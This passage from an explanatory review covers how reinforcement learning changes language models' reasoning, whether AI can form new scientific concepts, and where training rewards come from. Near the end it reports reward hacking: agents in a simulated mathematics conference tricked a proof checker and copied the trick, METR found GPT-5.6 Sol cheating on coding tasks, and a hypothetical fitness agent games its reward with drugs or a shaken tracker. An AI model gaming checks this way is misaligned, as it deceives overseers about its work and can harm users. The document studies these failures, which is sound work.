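and a model's score on a test is the average over the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large *k*, the score shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

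Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model solves six of them in 10 percent of its attempts at each, three in 1 percent, and the last one never. After RL, it solves the first six in 80 percent of its attempts at each but never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 48% |
| 16 | 53% | 60% |
| 256 | 88% | 60% |

RL has made the model more than seven times as accurate. But with 256 attempts, the base model overtakes the trained model, because it has a 92 percent chance of solving each of the three problems that the trained model can no longer solve.

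### The finding that base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and other models on programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

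The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO (the method behind DeepSeek-R1), and followed its scores during training.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
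| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The decline at 256 attempts is small compared with the gain at one. On an easier test, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent and then fell to 95.4 percent. The stronger evidence is that RL-trained models solved hardly any problems that their base models did not. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

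Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time brought out reasoning the base model already had, whereas training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. They suspect that pretraining is part of the reason. A pretrained model's attempts stay close to what it knows, and when it strays further it mostly writes nonsense, which gets no reward. They present this as a limit of current methods and suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment.

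*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by engineers on their own training runs, describes a similar result. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, their base model solved 20 and their RL-trained model solved 19. They cancelled a planned longer run but caution that the test was small and covered only their own training recipe.

Making a model more consistent is still valuable, because a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right.

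### Evidence for new abilities

The best-known reply to the paper by Yue's team is *ProRL*, published a month later by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, they periodically reset the reference copy of the model, which limits how far training can change it. They reported that the trained model solved some problems the starting model failed on every attempt, and that the largest gains came where the starting model was weakest.

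Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, tested the ProRL models on 115 school-level competition problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. Given the same number of attempts, the first ProRL model solved 7.8 percent and a version with more training solved 9.6 percent. Even these figures may overstate what RL added, because the starting model might have solved some of the 115 problems in a second set of 1,024 attempts. A problem that it solves once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60 percent chance of going unsolved in 1,024. Another RL-trained model, whose developers had encouraged more varied attempts, solved 21 percent of the problems its own starting model had failed. Two models trained to imitate a stronger model's long solutions reached 59 and 66 percent, but they had different base models, so their results are only loosely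 comparable.

*MATH-Beyond* contains only mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Training on mathematics lowered pass@1024 on most mathematics tests, as Yue's team would expect. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the same training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent.

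Cheng and colleagues also had a language model identify the approach behind each solution. The trained model used fewer approaches per question after RL, but 12.7 percent of its solutions followed one that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 solutions after RL used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that an approach is new, because an approach the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be absent from 44 percent of such sets of 16. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen the range of solved problems simply by making rare approaches more common.

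### Building new procedures from known parts

Experiments with artificial tasks can rule out more explanations, because the researchers know everything the model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model operations on strings of letters, such as reversing a string, and gave each operation a meaningless name. They then used RL to train the model on problems that required applying one operation to the result of another. The model learned to solve these problems and ones that combined more operations than it had practised. Practice on single operations did not have this effect.

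Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe also controlled pretraining in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, which might replace "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens on the harder problems.

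The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on other problems. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify logic circuits. Before RL, Qwen3-4B rarely solved the test problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. It also applied one shortcut that neither the examples nor the RL problems had required.

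This is good evidence that RL can teach a model new procedures. But the problems were hard because of the length limit, and the pretrained model already knew every rule it needed. RL taught it to compress a long solution, which is a smaller advance than discovering a rule that nobody had given it.

Other experiments found tighter limits on what RL can add. After RL, the models in *OMEGA* (2025) often scored above 69 percent on separate mathematical skills, but mostly failed problems that required two of those skills together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had first imitated some examples of two chained calculations learned through RL to chain three to five. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, even though it could do each calculation separately. This conflicts with the result of Yuan's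 team, possibly because their model had already read a lot of code, where applying one function to the result of another is common.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the practice problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL never raised pass@128 on problems in that range, because the models could already solve nearly all of them in 128 attempts. When the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they solved only occasionally, pass@128 on problems beyond the pretraining range rose by up to 42 points. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not bring the same gains, because those problems were too hard. A solution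 counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement.

Practice at the edge of a model's ability can produce something new by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate at each step to 90 percent, it succeeds in about 12 percent of attempts, so a solution that was out of practical reach becomes fairly common. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates abilities in this way.

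The model can't learn this from the 20-step problems, because it would almost never earn a reward. It could start with five-step problems, which it solves 3 percent of the time, and move to longer ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a broadly similar ordering of training often raised scores even at large *k*, where standard RL was less reliable.

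RL also works only if the base model has already learned the basics. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this by setting the same arithmetic in a different kind of story. When that setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL didn't carry the skill over to it. With 1 percent, all of it very short problems, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations. With the same total compute, mid-training on problems near the edge of the model's ability, followed by RL, beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems.

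Training for longer doesn't reliably help. In the experiment by Yue's team, more steps on one set of problems lowered pass@256. The ProRL recipe also differed in its variety of tasks and its resets, so its results can't be attributed to training length alone. The training objective may also matter. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a different objective solved every problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three more, though three problems are weak evidence for a general claim.

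Lucky guesses affect the results at large *k*. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue's team therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was valid. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics without explaining the whole result.

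A language model gives every possible text some probability, so even an untrained one could produce any proof given enough attempts. Whether RL added an ability therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Nobody can make a million attempts at every problem, and if we count only what a model can do in a practical number of attempts, RL sometimes does add abilities.

### What AlphaProof shows

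AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs, had known parts, problems of many difficulties and a checker that can't be satisfied by a lucky guess. Hubert and colleagues (2025) described its training in *Nature*:

1. They pretrained a network of 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. The network learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library that mathematicians have written in Lean, the language that the proof checker reads.
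3. A language model translated about a million human-written problems into Lean. It produced many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal problems.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's. The checker verified its proofs, and the network learned from them. A faulty translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof could practise on it as a different problem.
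5. For the hardest problems, the system generated many variants, such as simpler cases, and practised on those before it solved the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. However, people had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days for some of them, while contestants have nine hours in all.

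AlphaProof found most of its training proofs itself and kept learning from new problems during the competition, which supports the case for RL. But it also relied on human data, since people supplied the definitions, the first proofs and the problems from which the 80 million were generated. The medal doesn't show whether the network could have found the same proofs after imitation alone, given far more search. AlphaProof's result is consistent with the experiments in which RL built long solutions from parts that the model already had.

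### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

Toby Ord and Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that RL is an expensive way to learn, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. In *RL is even more information inefficient than you thought*, Patel added that it usually carries less. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

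When the model nearly always fails, another failure gives it almost no information. Seeing the right answer would give it $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the model's probability of producing that answer, so the information gained is greatest when $p$ is lowest.

| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
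| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

Measured in bits, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned very little from its reward for correct answers. It made about 5.3 million attempts during RL, so that reward carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold. The model could not have learned much mathematics from so little information, but it could have learned which parts of its existing knowledge to use.

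Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems RL had raised from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the RL-trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 percent of the gain. Making the base model favour its own most likely solutions more strongly brought no consistent gain on these problems, so RL had changed particular decisions and not just made the model more confident.

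The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the RL-trained model. The loss of variety that Yue's team observed may therefore be partly avoidable, although this method has to run two models at every step.

Developers can also skip attempts from which a model would learn nothing. In *PivotRL* (2026), researchers at Nvidia and Berkeley found that at 71 percent of randomly chosen points in recorded agent tasks, a model's sampled actions either all succeeded or all failed, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. On a software-repair test, training only at points with mixed results came close to the accuracy of full RL with a quarter of the interaction. The method reduces practice by starting from recorded demonstrations, so it still depends on existing data.

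The largest published study of how RL scales is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. In the form given by *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose authors have since updated it, the average reward after *C* units of compute is

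$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, its ceiling is 60 percent, *B* is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50 percent after 30,000 and 56 percent after 90,000. Each tripling of compute adds less, and the score never passes 60 percent.

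The ceiling applies to a particular model and training recipe, not to RL in general. A larger model in the study outperformed one with 8 billion parameters while using a sixth as much RL compute, so better pretraining can improve a model more than further RL. The curve also describes average accuracy on new problems like those in training, so it can't show whether RL lets a model solve harder kinds of problems. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves and found that how well the curves predicted later results depended on the training data and the test.

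### What follows for the four positions

These results best support the large laboratories' approach of pretraining followed by RL. RL can extend a model's abilities beyond what the base model does in practice, provided pretraining has supplied the component skills and the problems are hard enough but not too hard. But the laboratories have to keep producing problems at the edge of each new model's ability, rather than train for longer on the same ones, and nobody yet knows how to do that on a large scale in fields without an easy way to check answers.

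The base models' scores at large *k* give some support to Yudkowsky's argument. A model that solves 10 percent of competition problems in one attempt and 67 percent in 256 attempts has learned more from predicting text than its usual answers show. However, people have already solved these problems, and a checker is needed to pick out the model's right answers.

The evidence for Silver and Sutton's position is mixed. The rewriting experiments and AlphaProof show that practice can teach a system procedures nobody demonstrated. Yue's team also agrees with them that a pretrained model's habits can restrict exploration. But in the controlled experiments, RL failed whenever pretraining had left out the basic material, which counts against doing without human data in a domain as large as language. Silver and Sutton would expect longer interaction with the world to change this. *KARL* (2026) reports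 that agents trained by RL to search for information could answer some questions they had previously failed in all 16 attempts, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the ability is new.

The tiny amount of information in a reward fits LeCun's view that most learning comes from prediction. The experiments don't support his view that prediction has to start from sensory data, because the abilities that RL combined came from text. They also concern mathematics, code and puzzles, which a model can practise without acting in the physical world, so they don't show how well the same method would work there.

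## Whether systems trained on human concepts can form new ones

In the RL experiments, language models built new procedures from rules they already knew. Scientists sometimes go further and form a concept that nobody had before, such as force or natural selection. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that models trained mainly on human writing can't do this. They call it the abstraction barrier and credit it to Alexander Lerchner, one of the co-authors.

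### The abstraction barrier

In one thought experiment, a modern model is trained on the usual number of tokens, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. Its proponents think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Its training text would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models can use the concept of force because people worked it out from observations and wrote it down. On this view, benchmark scores have risen quickly because models are learning what people have already defined and can check, so progress beyond that knowledge may be slower.

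The thought experiment is a demanding test for one model. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In the 228 years between, thousands of people contributed mathematics, instruments and measurements. No person in 1680 could have reached Einstein's theory either. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did from Kepler's laws and Galileo's work on falling bodies.

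Lerchner himself makes a more radical argument, that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts because someone who has experiences must first connect physical reality to symbols. Taken literally, this means that even a robot with cameras couldn't discover such concepts unless it had experiences. Genewein and colleagues suggest, more mildly, that a superintelligence may have to form concepts from raw sensor data and refine them by acting in the world, which is close to what Silver, Sutton and LeCun propose. Genewein and colleagues add that a large collective might be superintelligent even if none of its members could form a new concept.

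### How fast experiments allow progress to go

A new concept is useful to science only if it leads to better predictions, and someone has to test those in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. An AI system could propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but researchers testing it would still have to wait for cells to divide. Simulation can't always replace the experiment, because nobody can simulate an organism or the weather precisely for long.

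The effect depends on how much of a project's time goes into experiments. If that share is *e*, and machines do the rest of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{e + (1-e)/s}$$

When *s* is 1,000, a project that spends 90 percent of its time on experiments becomes only 1.11 times as fast, while one that spends 1 percent becomes 91 times as fast. Better reasoning could also reduce the number of experiments needed, and laboratories can run many at once, but reasoning can't shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years.

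Some predictions can be tested against existing measurements. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts that general relativity gave the correct value for a shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, with nothing adjusted to fit. Astronomers had known of the shift for decades but had not explained it. The theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to check that. A machine could compare a new theory with every recorded measurement almost at once, so testing is a bottleneck only for predictions about things nobody has measured yet.

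Physicists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, but no experiment has shown which, if any, is right. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed another in an 83-page preprint he produced with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the theory covers only space without matter. It reportedly gives finite answers where such calculations usually give infinities, and reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Even if the mathematics is correct, agreement with known physics won't show that the theory describes nature.

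Human checking can be the slowest step in research even before any experiment begins. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who had ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models finished the draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

### Could a machine have found general relativity?

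In 2025, Demis Hassabis proposed testing this kind of creativity by asking whether an AI system with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He thought systems in 2025 clearly could not, and said that "there's still something missing".

In *LLMs can't jump*, his colleague Tom Zahavy (2026) tries to identify what is missing. He starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive leap from experience to basic assumptions, followed by deduction. Zahavy thinks language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but can't make the leap. He concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*.

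Zahavy's main reason is that a model learns from errors in its predictions, and Newton's physics made almost none. Astronomers had explained Mercury's orbit by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, and a system trained only to reduce its error might have done the same. Einstein imagined how it would feel to fall freely and realised that he wouldn't notice his own weight. Zahavy takes this as evidence that such insights draw on bodily experience.

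But Einstein also knew that Newton's gravity conflicted with his own special theory of relativity, from 1905. Special relativity implied that no influence travels faster than light, while Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. A system that checked theories against each other could have found this conflict without any new measurement. Finding it is much easier than inventing curved space-time to remove it, so Zahavy may still be right about that leap.

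Hassabis's test doesn't work on an ordinary model, because the model has already read about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

| Model | Cut-off for training text | Parameters | Training tokens |
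|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion |
| Talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, is the largest of these. Its training text includes Einstein's theory, so it can't be used for Hassabis's test, but the programmer Simon Willison notes on his weblog that its developers cite Hassabis's question as a reason to build such models. The developers used Talkie to calculate how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the improbability rose steeply for events after 1930 and peaked for those of the 1950s and 1960s. When Talkie was asked about a second world war, its answer described one as unlikely but named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint.

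GPT-1900 comes closer to the test. Its developer, Hla, used RL to train it to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics and explain why the old theory fails. One example is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on Hla's own physics evaluation and better performance from a later version. But someone who knows modern physics picked out the observations that matter for the model, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to guess which of many small puzzles would overturn the theory.

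Hla also trained *GPT-1905*, whose training text covers Max Planck's early work on radiation but not special relativity. It is a fairer candidate for the test, but DeepSeek used more than 800 times as much text for its larger V4 model, so GPT-1905 might fail simply because it is a weak model. Adding more old text can't fully solve this problem, since people published far less before 1905 than the web now holds.

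Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training data. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and Talkie learned facts about the United Nations despite a filter. The standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card for a version that Hla trained to avoid this. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests historical models for such leaks by measuring their surprise at 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. On average, surprise begins to rise around each model's cut-off date, as it should. But an average over many events could miss a single footnote about starlight bending near the Sun, which could be enough to spoil the test of relativity.

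### What a model of orbits learned

Researchers can control everything a model sees by training it on simulated planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. Its predicted positions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the true ones, but the forces it gave were nonsensical.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

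$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the transformer had already represented something like this law, further training on a few examples of the force should have been enough. The researchers fitted formulas to its answers on five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different laws. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

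The test may be somewhat unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contained little information about one of the quantities in the formula. The transformer was also small and trained only on orbits, whereas Newton could compare the Moon with falling objects. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so under his law its acceleration should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller. The apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, and dividing that by 3,600 gives 0.0027, which matches the Moon's acceleration in its orbit. A model that predicts only orbits can do so with ellipses, but one that had to predict both apples and moons would benefit from finding a single law.

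There is some evidence against the part of this reply that appeals to scale. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how Vafa's team turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer began with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't work out distances. In a simplified version of the problem, adding data helped less and less and widening the network hardly helped, but using only 128 bins helped dramatically.

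Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise so that it learned to cope with its own errors. It now predicted well, but by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's solution, they restricted the model to the two most recent positions. Two positions are enough if the model can work out the acceleration **a**, because for a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position is approximately

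$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The researchers searched the model's internal activity for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse. In the table, a value of 1 means that the quantity could be calculated exactly from that activity with a linear formula.

| Positions the model sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
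| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This result counts against the strict version of Lerchner's argument, because a network with no experience of pushing or pulling learned to represent force from coordinates alone. But the researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they found the force because they knew to look for it. The model that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate prediction would have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's more general law.

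### What AI systems discovered in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have produced results that were in nobody's training data. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The saving grows when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the new method needs (48/49)⁶, or about 88 percent, of the multiplications that Strassen's needs. Anyone can confirm that the method is correct by multiplying out its formulas.

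Google DeepMind researchers also reported in 2026 that AI systems had solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had gone unsolved for 56 years. IO+ says the systems combined language models with Lean, the proof checker that AlphaProof used. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked and that nobody had answered it before. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about.

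OpenAI's claims are larger and less settled. In September 2026 it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If correct, the proof would show that a solution can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, but it would leave open whether this can happen without the force. Genewein and colleagues list the result among AI's achievements, but cite only OpenAI for it.

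In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, and the company said the others could contain errors. Genewein and colleagues describe two other results, one from Claude and one from OpenAI, only as "candidate" refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

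Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). But a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the enzyme system may be new to science, but that doesn't show how much Claude contributed.

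The matrix method is enough to show that systems trained on human data can do more than repeat what people already know. A physics test also supports this. Sky News Arabia reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, and that some disagreements with the official solutions were due to the experts' mistakes.

These results are weak evidence of what pretraining alone can do, because the systems also relied on RL, search or proof checkers. It is also unclear whether any of the results involved a new concept. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas and creating a new field. They place AI's achievements so far, including new theorems and AlphaFold's protein structures, mostly in the first two groups. Erdős had already decided which problems were worth posing. The physicist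 Suvrat Raju told Sky News Arabia that current models lack the "scientific taste" to make such choices.

But solving a posed problem can involve forming a new concept. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists now use everywhere, while working on the old question of which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots. A machine's proof might contain something comparable, but Lean can't detect it. Mathematicians would have to see whether a definition from the proof helped them with other problems, which may take years.

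## Where rewards can come from when success is hard to check

Most intellectual work has no equivalent of a proof checker, but RL still needs a score for each attempt. Developers can get that score in five main ways. The table starts with the one that measures success most directly.

| Source of reward | Example | Main strength | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | A unit test runs the program | Fast, cheap and consistent | Covers only what the test specifies |
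| Measured outcome | A farmer weighs the harvest | Can reward ideas that experts would have rejected | Slow, noisy and open to manipulation |
| Human rating | A doctor compares two pieces of advice | Works for almost any task | Expensive, and can't reward merits the rater misses |
| Model judge | A reward model predicts the doctor's choice | Rates millions of answers cheaply | Copies the raters' mistakes and adds its own |
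| Written rubric | A model ticks off points that good advice should include | Shows why an answer scored well | Omits whatever its author didn't list |

### How models get past exact checks

A program can pass every unit test and still be poor work. Tom Reed writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

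The check can also have a bug. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to make the proof checker accept a trivial problem in place of the real one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the study think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions or call in a person.

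Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software.

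METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours for Sol. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. In training, every undetected cheat would have earned the full reward, so RL would have made cheating more likely.

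### Combining measured outcomes into a reward

Silver and Sutton favour measured outcomes because they think experts' blind spots usually put an "impenetrable" ceiling on a system trained on their ratings. They point out that the world offers many quantities to measure instead, such as profit, exam results, energy use and the strength of a material.

But few people would want an agent to maximise any one of these. Even if a single reward were enough to produce intelligence, as Silver and Sutton have suggested, users would still want to choose the agent's goals. They therefore sketch a reward that adapts to the user:

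1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network receives a record of the agent's dealings with the user and the world. It selects measurements that fit the goal, here heart rate, sleep duration and steps, and combines them into one number.
3. The agent learns by RL to raise that number.
4. From time to time, the user reports how satisfied they are.
5. A higher-level training process uses these reports to adjust the network, changing which measurements count and how much.

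A few reports from the user could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements. Silver and Sutton give no formula, but a simple invented one shows how the scheme could work. Suppose the user has a resting heart rate of 70 beats per minute, sleeps six hours a night and takes 5,000 steps a day. The network rewards a lower heart rate *h*, more hours of sleep *s* and more steps *n*:

$$r = w_1\,\frac{70-h}{10} + w_2\,(s-6) + w_3\,\frac{n-5000}{5000}$$

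At first the three weights are equal. The last column of the table shows the rewards after the user complains about one of the plans.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise and an earlier bedtime | 65 | 6.5 hours | 8,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Very long walks on a bad knee | 68 | 6 hours | 20,000 | 1.07 | 0.39 |
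| Sedatives and a drug that slows the heart | 60 | 9 hours | 5,000 | 1.33 | 1.80 |

Suppose the agent initially knows only the first two plans. It recommends the long walks, and the user complains that their knee hurts. The higher-level process then changes the weights to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so moderate exercise now earns more reward. The correction works as Silver and Sutton intend.

The agent then discovers the drugs, which lower the heart rate and lengthen sleep without making the user any fitter. The user may feel rested enough to report satisfaction. Changing the weights again can't solve this, because any weight on steps large enough to make exercise score higher than the drugs also makes the long walks score higher than exercise. The agent could raise the step count even more easily by attaching the user's tracker to a machine that shakes it.

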